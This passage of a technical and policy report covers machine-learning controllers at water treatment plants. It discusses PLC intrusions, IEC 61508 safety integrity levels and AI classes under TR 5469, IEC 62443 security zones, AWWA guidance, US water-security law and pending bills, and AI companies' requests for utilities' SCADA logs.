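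If a PLC loses its connection, a model may keep receiving the last values the PLC sent. A dosing model like K-water's would then keep calculating the dose for clear water even after a storm had made the river muddy. The checks that catch a frozen instrument would also catch this, but they could miss false readings that vary plausibly. To detect those, staff need a measurement that doesn't pass through the compromised PLC, such as a hand-held test or a gauge on the tank itself.

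A model that keeps training can also learn from the false readings. Restoring the PLC from a clean backup, as Braham did with its affected system, would not undo what the model had learned. The utility would also need to restore a copy of the model from before the intrusion and exclude the affected records from later training, both of which require knowing when the intrusion began.

Limits on the model's output may fail at the same time as its inputs. At one site in the July update, attackers had overridden the PLC's instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. Attackers could override a setpoint limit or a supervisor running on that PLC in the same way. Physical limits, such as the size of a dosing pump, would still hold, as would a trip that did not depend on the same controller.

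A plant that disconnects from the internet also loses any model that runs on a supplier's servers. Braham was still disconnected a week after the attack, so a utility must be able to operate without such a model for much longer than a brief network fault lasts. Network separation, which IEC 62443 and AWWA's guidance cover, reduces the chance that a utility will have to operate without the model.

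Pump scheduling could reduce the stored water that gives staff time to respond. The cost-saving plan described earlier lets a tank fall from 60 to 40 cubic metres while electricity is expensive. If customers draw 10 cubic metres an hour, a shutdown at the end of that period would leave four hours of water instead of six. The utility can prevent this by setting a higher minimum level, based on how long staff take to reach the site and start the pumps by hand, but it would give up some of the savings.

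Manual operation also depends on skills that automation can erode, as official guidance on AI warns. The July attacks show that several utilities could still run wells, pumps and towers by hand, but they provide much less evidence about chemical treatment. Choosing a coagulant dose for water from a flooded river takes more judgement than starting a pump. Regular periods of manual dosing would help maintain that skill, especially if some took place on days when the water was hard to treat.

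## IEC 61508 and the rules for machine learning in safety functions

A trip that stops the chlorine pump at a fixed limit protects customers from an overdose, whatever the cause. But its analyser, logic and valve must all work when needed, which may be only once in several years. Engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard from 1998, to decide how reliable such a safety function must be and to show that it is. The standard assumes that people have specified the software and can review it, so it fits a trained model poorly.

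### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the 16 phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle, from first concept to decommissioning. Engineers first define the equipment in scope, such as a chlorination stage, and identify the events that could hurt people. They estimate how often each event would happen and compare that with the frequency that the company, the authorities or society will accept. Safeguards must reduce the estimated frequency to the accepted one. The share of that reduction that engineers assign to an automatic safety function determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

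Suppose a plant's dosing equipment would produce a dangerous overdose once every two years, and the utility will accept an overdose reaching customers once every 1,000 years. The safeguards must cut the frequency by a factor of 500. If staff catch nine overdoses in ten with routine hand-held tests, the automatic trip has to provide the remaining factor of 50. It may fail at most once in 50 demands, a probability of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band.

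If the utility then installs a learned controller that overdoses four times as often, the same trip must fail no more than once in 200 demands. That is a probability of 0.005, which requires SIL 2, so the existing trip is no longer good enough even though it hasn't changed.

If the plant needs a safety function less than once a year on average, the standard measures the function's reliability by the probability that it fails when called on. If the plant needs the function more often, or the function runs all the time, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

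| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC 61508 does not let a plant claim a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour (one failure in about 11 years) for its ordinary control system unless it treats that system as safety-related and applies the standard to it. A utility therefore can't relax the requirements on its trip just by asserting that its learned controller almost never goes wrong.

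### Random and systematic failures

Hardware wears out, so a valve that has to close only once in several years may have seized since staff last moved it. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ and staff test the valve every τ hours, the average probability that it is stuck when needed is about λτ/2. With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, that probability is 0.0088, just inside SIL 2. Testing every six months halves it because faults stay hidden for less time, although the valve is no more reliable. A second valve also helps, to the extent that the two fail independently.

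Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or procedure. If a programmer enters a chlorine limit of 40 mg/L instead of 4, the trip will miss every overdose between those values, and a spare controller running the same program will miss them too. No formula like λτ/2 gives the probability of such a failure. The standard instead requires a development process in which people write down the requirements, design the software in stages, check each stage against the one before, and test the result against the specification.

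These rules become stricter as the SIL rises. At every level, IEC 61508 highly recommends strongly typed programming languages, which catch certain coding errors automatically. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it adds systematic checks for error-prone language features. As Lundteigen points out, calculated failure probabilities leave out some types of failure and rest on uncertain data, so a SIL sets how much care the design needs as well as a failure probability.

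### IEC 61511 and water utilities

The main users of IEC 61508 are manufacturers, who use it to develop and certify products such as safety PLCs. IEC 61511 is the companion standard for companies that build those products into a process plant and for the plant's owner. The owner remains responsible for the whole lifecycle, even if contractors do the design. During operation, which may last 10 to 30 years, staff record failures, recalculate the failure probability and review every proposed change. Changing a single trip setpoint can require them to revisit the hazard analysis.

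There seems to be no published count of the water utilities that apply either standard. Lundteigen's chart of sector standards related to IEC 61508 includes process plants, nuclear power, railways and cars, but not water. A waterworks would most naturally use IEC 61511. Some utilities may own certified safety equipment without following the rest of the process. The certificate covers the product, so it can't show that the utility found the right hazards or set the right limit.

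### Why learned models fit badly

An engineer can write a requirement such as "close the outlet valve within 10 seconds when chlorine exceeds 4 mg/L" and test whether the trip meets it. With a learned model, much of the requirement is implicit in the training data. If a plant's records contain no diesel spill, the model has no example to learn from, and there may be no written requirement to reveal the gap.

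ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, gives a similar example from road vehicles. A developer may want a model to detect every pedestrian on the road, but it is hard to define every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition of the report as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

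A trained model's errors are also systematic. If its parameters are fixed, it will normally give the same answer to the same readings, and it does not wear out. It fails when the plant receives a type of water that the model handles wrongly. Running a second copy adds no protection against these errors, and repeating last year's test will give the same result.

Engineers can review the libraries that do a model's arithmetic much as they would any other software, but they learn little from this about how the model will behave. TR 5469 therefore treats coding standards as applicable to the libraries but "very difficult" to apply to the models. It considers formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) hardly possible for a whole AI system. Black-box testing and performance testing still apply.

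Some models are easier to review than others. K-water's coagulant formulas use four measurements, so a reviewer could read them and calculate the dose for any combination of values, but could not usefully do the same for a large neural network. Even with a simple formula, reading it doesn't show whether the dose is right for floodwater unlike any the plant has treated.

### AI in the 2010 edition and the third edition

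The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, has software tables that rate techniques for each SIL, and one of them includes artificial intelligence. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the technique is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 or 4. The standard still allows a developer to use a technique with that rating, but the developer must justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor.

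The entry also covers less than its reputation suggests. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI that helps a system respond to faults and doesn't directly rate a trained model that performs the safety function. Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7 of the standard, according to which AI can efficiently support supervisory actions in "diverse channels", meaning parallel systems that work in different ways.

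Lundteigen takes the stricter view that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all. The supporting argument concerns properties that the standard calls for in safety software, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and doesn't depend on the fault-correction entry. A developer who persuaded an assessor on that entry would still have the harder task of demonstrating those properties.

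The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on Part 1 and on Part 3, which covers software, closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *IEC 61508-3 ED3*.

The published list of changes to Part 3 includes a separate annex on "data driven systems" and new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The list does not mention AI, and "data driven systems" need not mean machine learning. A draft from early 2025, listed in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), had an annex on systems "configured by application data", a phrase that covers ordinary software that engineers adapt by filling in values. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by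 the consultancy Gofore, says the new edition makes "some provision" for non-deterministic algorithms, without going into detail. Developers of learned models will probably still have to look elsewhere for detailed rules.

### The usage levels and classes of TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies an AI component by its use and by how well engineers can assure its technology. The usage scale has six levels. The waterworks examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

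| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A model that decides when to shut the outlet |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the trip's analyser for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the trip's logic |
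| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot | A tool that helps develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A dosing controller with a separate trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A maintenance model that works on exported data |

The second scale has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. No known methods can do this for Class III. One component may span several classes, since the libraries a neural network uses can be Class I while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

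Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. At Levels A1 to C, Class II technology must meet those standards and additional requirements, which the developer puts together for each use from the methods in the report. According to the report, there is no known adequate approach for Class III technology at these levels. At Level D the class doesn't matter, because the component is isolated from the safety function.

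The scheme also requires components at Levels A1 to C to complete all learning during development, and only Level D components may continue learning in operation. Aalborg University's pump controller, which learned while it ran the network, would not qualify for Level C in its original form.

### An alarm, a dosing controller and a shutdown

An anomaly alarm that gives operators an extra warning belongs at Level C, provided the plant would be acceptably safe without it. Its level is less clear if the utility counts on operators to respond to it. In the earlier calculation, staff caught nine overdoses in ten. Suppose they did so only because a learned detector alerted them. If the detector stopped raising alerts, demands on the trip would increase tenfold. The detector would then arguably be part of a safety function, even though a person makes the decision. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed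 AI Act* (2022) lists decision-support tools among the systems to which IEC 61508 can apply, if their wrong results may affect safety.

A learned dosing controller with an independent trip also fits Level C, since the report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A utility might argue for Level D by having a separate device reject every dose near the trip's limit. The report requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" for Level D, which leaves an assessor to decide what is sufficient.

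The choice between Level C and Level D matters greatly for a deep neural network, because it is a Class III component. Level C has no recognised route to approval for that class, even when a conventional trip backs up the network. At Level D, the network's class would be irrelevant.

Without an independent trip, the water's safety may depend on the dosing controller. Lundteigen notes that control functions fall within functional safety if safety depends on them continuously. The controller would then be at Level A1, and the per-hour failure rates would apply to it. K-water has not published its safeguards, so an outsider can't tell which level applies to its system.

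A learned emergency shutdown is at Level A1, but assessors could disagree about its class. A short decision tree that follows well-understood chemistry might qualify as Class I. A deep network trained on past incidents would be Class II if the assessor accepted that extra testing and monitoring could make up for the parts nobody can review, and Class III otherwise. The report presents its table as an example and sets no numerical threshold between Classes II and III, so one assessor could let a project go ahead on evidence that another would reject.

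In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the report's description of AI does not fit learned control. The report describes a model that contains knowledge and a conventional algorithm that uses the model to produce, for instance, a prediction. In an adaptive controller, the neural network sends commands directly to the equipment, with no conventional algorithm in between. Ladkin concludes that the report does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

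The objection is stronger for a reinforcement-learning controller that operates valves directly than for a system like K-water's, in which a formula predicts a dose and other software passes it to the pump. Ladkin acknowledges that the report gives a prediction only as an example of an output, but an engineer assessing a direct controller would still find little guidance in the report's basic architecture.

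### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 contains only guidance, so nobody can comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says on its page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that these requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and the use of AI to design or verify safety functions. Developers are to use the specification alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the group writing it combines the international committees for AI and for functional safety.

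The project began as a single document. ISO and IEC deleted that project on 6 May 2024, as ISS's *ISO/IEC WD TS 22440* records, and registered Part 1 as a new project the same day, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. They were evidently reorganising the work rather than abandoning it. A voting and comment period for Part 3, which gives examples, ended on 10 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*. Lundteigen's text, updated in July 2026, still describes the work as in progress.

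### How many failure-free hours a SIL would take

If engineers can't review a model's behaviour, they could try to establish its reliability by running it. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*rT*). A failure-free run gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* once it is long enough to make that probability 5%:

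exp(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For the upper bound of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, *T* is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. For a function that acts on demand, a similar calculation gives about 3/*p* successful demands, where *p* is the probability of failure.

| SIL | Failure-free operation needed | Successful demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 years | 30 |
| 2 | 342 years | 300 |
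| 3 | 3,420 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 34,200 years | 30,000 |

One failure during the run raises the total for SIL 1 from about 34 years to about 54. Conventional software would need just as long a run, but engineers approve a simple trip, such as one that compares two numbers, mainly on its specification, its reviews and the simplicity of its logic. A learned model offers less of that evidence, so its approval has to depend more on testing.

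A model that always responds to the same readings in the same way can still have a failure rate, because the condition of the water varies randomly. If the model goes wrong only when the river is both very cold and very muddy, it fails as often as the river gets into that state. Such conditions tend to last for days and recur in certain seasons, so failures are neither independent nor evenly spread. A failure-free record from a dry decade could therefore be a poor guide to how the model will perform in a wet one.

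The calculation also assumes that staff notice every dangerous failure. They could record an underdose of chlorine as a success if it makes nobody obviously ill. The evidence applies only to similar operating conditions. If the utility switches to another river or replaces an analyser with a different type, the earlier operating hours may no longer be relevant.

Several plants could collect evidence faster than one. If K-water's 43 plants all ran an identical controller in comparable conditions, they would accumulate 34 years of operation in under ten months. But the plants' rivers differ, and models fitted to different plants' records are different models. Good results at 42 plants would be encouraging for the 43rd, but not equivalent to operating hours there.

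Retraining produces a new model that may correct old errors and introduce others, so the hours its predecessor ran are not a sample of its behaviour. If a utility retrains every month and restarts the count each time, a failure-free month of 730 hours rules out only failure rates above about one every ten days. An engineer could argue that a small update is unlikely to have made the model much worse, and regression tests on past storms would support that. This argument may be sound, but it adds an assumption that the 3/*r* formula doesn't contain.

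The figures for demands look more achievable. Engineers could test a learned shutdown on 300 simulated overdoses in an afternoon. If it stopped all of them, it would appear to meet SIL 2. However, the tests would have to include different kinds of overdose in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and few plants have had enough real overdoses to know those proportions. For example, testing 300 variations of one stuck pump would provide almost no evidence of whether the shutdown would work after a mislabelled chemical delivery.

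Specialists have not agreed on how much weight to give such tests. TR 5469 accepts probabilistic testing for AI and calls for a target probability and a systematically specified test set. Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety software as controversial, and Gofore's article treats the amount of testing needed for non-deterministic algorithms as an open question.

### Whether to allow learning in safety functions

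Conventional trips are already adequate for many hazards at a waterworks. Chlorine above a fixed limit is dangerous regardless of the model's estimate of river conditions, and a separate analyser can detect it with a simple comparison. A learned trip would require a lot of safety evidence for little benefit. It would also have to work correctly in rare emergencies, where training data are scarcest. A utility can use a learned controller to save chemicals and conventional trips for protection, so that preventing harm never depends solely on an unproven model.

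Ladkin describes a case in which a company removed a safeguard of this kind. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the manufacturer Volvo's automatic braking system, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

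One argument for allowing learned models in safety functions is that fixed limits don't describe some hazards well. For example, a contaminated intake may show up only as an unusual combination of readings. If a model recognised the contamination an hour before the operators did, excluding the model from the safety function would also carry a risk.

The history of industrial PLCs also offers some support. According to Lundteigen, many engineers opposed using PLCs for safety when they arrived in the 1980s. These engineers regarded relays as easier to understand and verify, and worried that software could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry eventually responded by developing IEC 61508, and safety PLCs are now routine. But the precedent is limited, because the solution for PLCs was to specify the software precisely and review it at every stage, and both are hard to do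 with a trained model.

Aviation is a closer comparison. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls. Some of the flights tested how a pilot might keep control of the aircraft after damage. Engineers verified such networks with a very large number of simulated flights. But the aircraft had a human pilot and flew over a sparsely populated desert, while a town's water supply can't be run away from the people who depend on it.

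One workable arrangement follows the remark about diverse channels in Part 7 of the standard. The utility leaves the conventional trip unchanged and runs a fixed learned model in parallel that can start a shutdown but cannot prevent one. If the model misses a hazard, the conventional trip can still shut the process down. The utility claims no risk reduction from the model until it has evidence to support the claim.

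False shutdowns then become the main danger. At a chemical plant they mostly cost money, but a waterworks can stay shut only until its storage tanks run low. A model that caused even one false shutdown a month could make the supply less safe overall. A utility could first run the model with its shutdown command disconnected, record each time it would have shut the plant down, and have staff check whether there was really a problem with the water.

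## IEC 62443 and AWWA guidance on securing control systems

An intruder can make an otherwise safe learned controller dangerous by altering its inputs or commands. IEC 62443, a series of international standards, is the usual framework for protecting industrial equipment from such interference. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) publishes simpler guidance for utilities. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. US federal law requires larger utilities to assess their cyber risks but does not prescribe particular protections.

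### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC develops the IEC 62443 series with the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body. According to ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, the plant's owner assesses the risks, divides the control system into zones and conduits, and specifies a target security level. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a set of communication channels between zones.

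The four security levels in IEC 62443 describe the kind of attacker that the defences should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or untargeted interference, such as ordinary malware. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 covers attackers who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources, and Level 4 covers attackers with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation. These levels are separate from the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, which grade reliability, so a dosing system at security level 3 could still regularly miscalculate the dose.

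Suppose a river plant rents a coagulant-dosing model that runs on its supplier's servers. The plant's owner might draw up the following scheme (the levels are illustrative).

| Zone or conduit | What it contains or carries | Target level | Achieved level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection zone | High-chlorine trip with its own analyser and valve | 3 | 3 |
| Control zone | PLCs, dosing pumps and other analysers | 3 | 1 |
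| Supervision zone | SCADA servers and operators' screens | 2 | 2 |
| Exchange zone | A copy of the historian and a server that receives doses | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud zone | The supplier's dosing model | 2 | Unknown |
| Conduit between exchange and cloud | Readings going out and doses coming back | 2 | 2 |
| Conduit from supplier to control zone | Maintenance sessions | 3 | 1 |

The achieved level is the protection actually in place, which may be lower than the equipment can provide. The PLCs here might be capable of level 3 but achieve only level 1 because all staff share one account. The owner can close the gap, remove the connection that creates the risk, or accept the risk that remains.

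The right target security level for the cloud zone depends on what the plant does with the model's output. Level 2 may be enough while an operator approves each dose. If the doses go straight to the PLC, anyone who controls the model also controls the pump within the PLC's limits, so the target should arguably rise to 3.

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) lists seven groups of technical requirements in the series: identification and authentication, use control (what each user may do), system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. An owner can set a different security level for each group, since a single level for all seven can hide a weakness in one. For example, the coagulant dose needs little secrecy, so level 1 may be enough for confidentiality in the control zone, but integrity needs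 level 3 because changing the dose affects the water.

The same document applies the series to internet-connected equipment. It warns against treating the Purdue model as a security design, because the model's creators meant it only to classify equipment by function. One connected device can now perform functions at several Purdue levels and may need a zone of its own.

### Who is responsible for what

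The owner is accountable for the control system's security throughout its life and decides how much risk is acceptable. The integrator designs and installs the security measures and checks that they work. The product supplier builds security features into the equipment and supports them afterwards. A maintenance provider looks after the finished system. IEC adds a role for the cloud service provider.

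In the example, the supplier delivered PLCs that could support individual accounts. The integrator should have set those accounts up and tested them, and the owner should have noticed that nobody had. These responsibilities are harder to separate with the dosing model, because one company may develop, host and maintain it, and would then be checking its own work. The owner would still be accountable, since IEC leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the owner even when someone else runs the cloud service.

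### A cloud-hosted dosing model

The existing parts of the series cover much of the traffic between the plant and the model. Part 3-3 sets technical requirements for systems, and Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products. The consultancy SEQRED's guide, *IEC 62443*, also lists parts on patch management (2-3) and service providers (2-4).

| Flow | Protection that the series already covers | What can still go wrong |
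|---|---|---|
| Readings leave the plant | Encryption, authentication and limits on what crosses the zone boundary | A fouled analyser sends a false reading over a secure link |
| Recommended doses return | Authentication, protection against alteration and checks on incoming values | The dose is genuine but wrong for the river |
| The supplier updates the model | Checks that software is unaltered, patch management and secure development | The new model performs worse than the old one |
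| The supplier's staff connect | Individual accounts, limited rights and records of each session | An authorised engineer makes a mistake |

Suppose river water needs 30 mg/L of alum after a storm and the PLC accepts any dose from 10 to 50 mg/L. If the model recommends 14 mg/L, the message can carry a valid signature, arrive unaltered and pass the range check. The water gets less than half the alum it needs, without any security breach.

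*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA and its partner agencies, advises using one-way links, which protect the plant while sending its readings out. Recommended doses cannot return over such a link, so the owner must either open a second channel or have an operator enter each dose by hand. Manual entry is slower but gives the operator a chance to reject a dose.

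Updates are a particular problem when the model runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier can replace the model without sending any software to the plant, so the plant's software checks never take place, and staff may first notice the change as a different dose. If the model ran at the plant, each new version would arrive as a file, and staff could check its signature, test it on old storm records and keep the previous version. For a model on the supplier's servers, the owner needs a contract that requires notice of every update and allows staff to go back to the earlier version.

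The IEC guidance partly covers the case of a wrong dose. IEC says that when an outside service performs a function, the owner needs to confirm that the service performs as expected and communicates securely. It also describes continuing checks after the first one. But the owner has to choose the performance measures, and IEC acknowledges that the main series does not yet discuss this broader idea of trustworthiness. The guidance is also temporary, and IEC will withdraw it automatically after four years.

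The plant also needs to keep dosing when the link fails. In a separate paper on cloud computing, ISA advises owners to design for lost connections by deciding which functions stay on site. Here the PLC could run a simple dosing formula on site, using the plant's own turbidity and flow readings.

### Training data and ISA's position on AI

ISA (2025) announced a position paper on AI, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, in November 2025. The paper lists data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, among "genuinely new forms of attack". It says AI has "no well-established assurance regime" and lacks clear standards. ISA recommends IEC 62443 as a starting point but sets no requirements specific to AI. IEC does not appear to have published an equivalent paper, and the stated scope of its 2025 document on connected equipment doesn't mention AI.

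IEC 62443 is a reasonable starting point because a learned controller runs on ordinary computers and networks that need the usual protection. The standard's integrity requirements also help protect plant records once the historian has stored them. But meeting those requirements doesn't ensure that a reading was correct when the instrument took it, or that the records include enough storms to train a dosing model.

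Responsibility for training data is also unclear. The supplier seems responsible for how the model was trained, since the model is part of its product. But the training records come from the owner's instruments, and only the plant's staff are likely to know if an analyser was fouled when it took the readings. Unless the contract assigns the job of checking the records, each side could assume the other has done it.

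ISA also warns that a few large corporations dominate AI services, which creates single points of failure. A specialist dosing supplier could create the same problem on a smaller scale. If 40 utilities rent its model, one intrusion or bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

### AWWA's guidance and standards

AWWA's cybersecurity guidance is easier for a utility without security engineers to use. Staff answer an online tool's questions about how they use technology, such as whether anyone can operate equipment remotely, and the tool lists recommended measures in order of priority. Because the tool relies on what staff report, it can't identify a connection that nobody remembers. AWWA also publishes a Getting Started Guide, and AWWA (2026) pointed utilities to both the tool and the guide after the July attacks.

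AWWA also has two voluntary standards in this area. G430, which it revised in 2014, describes what a utility's security programme should contain, including clear responsibilities, access control and emergency plans. J100, which has a 2021 edition, is a method for estimating risk. For each pairing of an asset with a threat,

risk = consequence × vulnerability × threat likelihood

Vulnerability here is the probability that the event, if it happens, causes the estimated consequence. Suppose a successful attack on a plant's dosing controls would cost $2 million, an attempt would succeed half the time, and the chance of an attempt is 2% a year. The risk is then $20,000 a year. If separating the networks cuts the chance of success to 10%, the risk falls to $4,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to $16,000 a year on the separation.

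If the same attack would cost a small town $100,000, the improvement would be worth only $800 a year, so the calculation can justify doing very little at a small plant. It can also leave out the added cost when attackers reach many small plants at once, as they did in July, and the plants compete for the same technicians and state help.

The formula is better suited to attacks on a learned controller than to the controller's own errors. Staff could add model drift as another hazard, but they would need to know how often it leads to a dangerous dose, and few plants have enough operating history to determine that.

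None of these AWWA documents is a standard for judging whether a learned controller doses correctly. The ISO guideline that AWWA backs is still a draft.

### What US law requires

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks from malevolent acts and natural hazards and to prepare emergency response plans (Congressional Research Service, *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*, 2026). The assessment must cover automated systems and their security. Each utility certifies its own assessment to EPA and reviews it every five years.

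A learned dosing controller is an automated system, so a utility should include it in its assessment. But model drift is neither a malevolent act nor a natural hazard. A utility could therefore complete the assessment in good faith by considering attacks on the controller, without checking whether the controller works.

The requirement exempts about 81% of community water systems because they are too small, but these systems serve only 7% of all community water system customers. Braham, the Minnesota town that lost its well and treatment plant in July, is below the threshold.

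Compliance among larger systems is poor. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law. Inspectors may have concentrated on systems they suspected of violations, so the rate for all utilities could be lower. EPA's inspector general separately found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. Those 97 serve about 26.6 million people.

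In March 2023 EPA tried to go further without a new law by issuing a memorandum that told states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the on-site inspections they carry out every three years. Opponents asked a court to review the memorandum, arguing that EPA had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers. EPA withdrew it that October.

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, Hinchman (2026) reports that EPA later reviewed its own authority and found significant limits, particularly over wastewater plants and small drinking-water systems. He describes efforts to improve the sector's cybersecurity as voluntary and warns that proposed cuts at CISA could reduce the help available to utilities.

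### Proposals after the July attacks

Two bills would create binding standards. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 7 August. *H.R. 2594* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) predates the attacks, and on 5 August AWWA (2026) urged Congress to consider it. The table compares the two bills and also draws on the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* from Senator Schiff's office (2026).

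| | Water Cyber Shield Act | H.R. 2594 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | EPA, with advice from utilities, states and other agencies | An independent organisation with water-sector expertise, subject to EPA approval |
| Systems covered | Drinking-water systems of all sizes, with different standards possible; large wastewater plants | Drinking-water and wastewater systems serving at least 3,300 people |
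| Checks | EPA or a state inspects a representative sample each year | Utilities attest to compliance yearly; outside assessment at least every five years |
| Enforcement | EPA or a state can require corrections | Fines of up to $25,000 a day |
| Money | $300 million for drinking water and $300 million for wastewater | Fees charged to end-users to fund the organisation |

Neither bill had advanced by 28 August, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026). On 4 December three House members introduced their own Water Cyber Shield Act, Targeted News Service reports.

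Utilities' main objection to new rules is cost. A basic security programme costing $50,000 a year would come to about $29 per resident in a town of 1,700 and 10 cents in a city of 500,000. Willson (2026) reports in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that small utilities already have few staff and price-sensitive customers. Hinchman adds that spending on cybersecurity competes with spending to meet water-quality rules. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible for the Senate bill, told Willson that utilities needed more resources. The bill's $300 million for drinking water would come to about $6,000 per community water system if EPA divided it equally, though the bill gives priority to small and high-risk systems.

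Supporters of binding rules reply that many of the missing protections are old and basic. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the July attackers had exploited weaknesses that basic controls had been able to address for decades. Customers also can't switch to a safer water supplier, so a utility faces little commercial pressure to improve. The National Association of Water Companies, which represents private utilities, says that more than 90% of its members have comprehensive cybersecurity plans. It says many other utilities lack basic protections but gives no figure for them (NAWC, 2026).

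Both sides can cite the poor compliance with the 2018 law. It shows that letting utilities certify themselves hasn't worked well, but also that a requirement doesn't give a utility the staff to meet it. Binding standards will therefore probably need both inspections and funding.

Much of the industry now accepts the need for a national minimum, so the dispute is increasingly about who sets it. AWWA supports nationwide requirements but opposes a single standard for every utility. In November NAWC welcomed a cybersecurity resolution by state utility commissioners and repeated its call for an independent body like the one in H.R. 2594, which would resemble the body that writes cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid. The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems, unlike the grid, are mostly unconnected, so a failure at one usually stays local. It also notes that collecting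 utilities' vulnerability assessments in one place could create a target for attackers.

Both bills define a cybersecurity incident as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, essential electronic systems. An unexplained dose from a learned controller might count as suspicious until staff found the cause, much as the changed setpoint at Oldsmar did. Once they traced the dose to poor training data, it would be hard to call it a security matter. Either bill could therefore make learned controllers harder to tamper with but leave their accuracy unregulated.

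### AI companies' requests for SCADA logs

In June 2026 AWWA and WaterISAC warned that AI service providers had used public-records laws to ask several utilities for operating data. WaterISAC's *Safeguarding Sensitive Operational Information* (2026) describes a request for "all SCADA logs for 2026" covering treatment, distribution and wastewater. The requester also sought daily or hourly records of flows, water quality, tank levels, and energy use or equipment running times, and appeared to know which data historian the utility used. WaterISAC said it was unclear how the company would use the data.

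EPA issued its own advice on 5 June, according to SCADA and Beyond's *SCADA Data Is Not Just Data*. It asked utilities to consider how sensitive the information was and decide whether to release it, and on what conditions, within their state's law, rather than telling them to refuse. The agency agreed with AWWA and WaterISAC that combining data from many utilities could reveal patterns and vulnerabilities, even if each request looked harmless. State exemptions differ, and WaterISAC recommends a 2019 AWWA report that summarises them.

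The requested records are also much of what a developer would need to train a dosing or pumping model, or an independent researcher to test one. Refusing every request would protect the plants but make it harder for outsiders to check suppliers' claims. The Senate bill would further restrict public access by exempting utilities' submitted security documents from public-records laws, although EPA or a state could still review them.

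A utility can release some evidence at much lower risk. Yearly counts of how often operators overrode a model, or how often treated water exceeded a turbidity limit, would help outsiders judge the model without showing how full the town's tanks are each hour. The utility could share more detailed records with a researcher under a confidentiality agreement, if state law allows it.

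## The 2025 joint agency guidance and the EU AI Act

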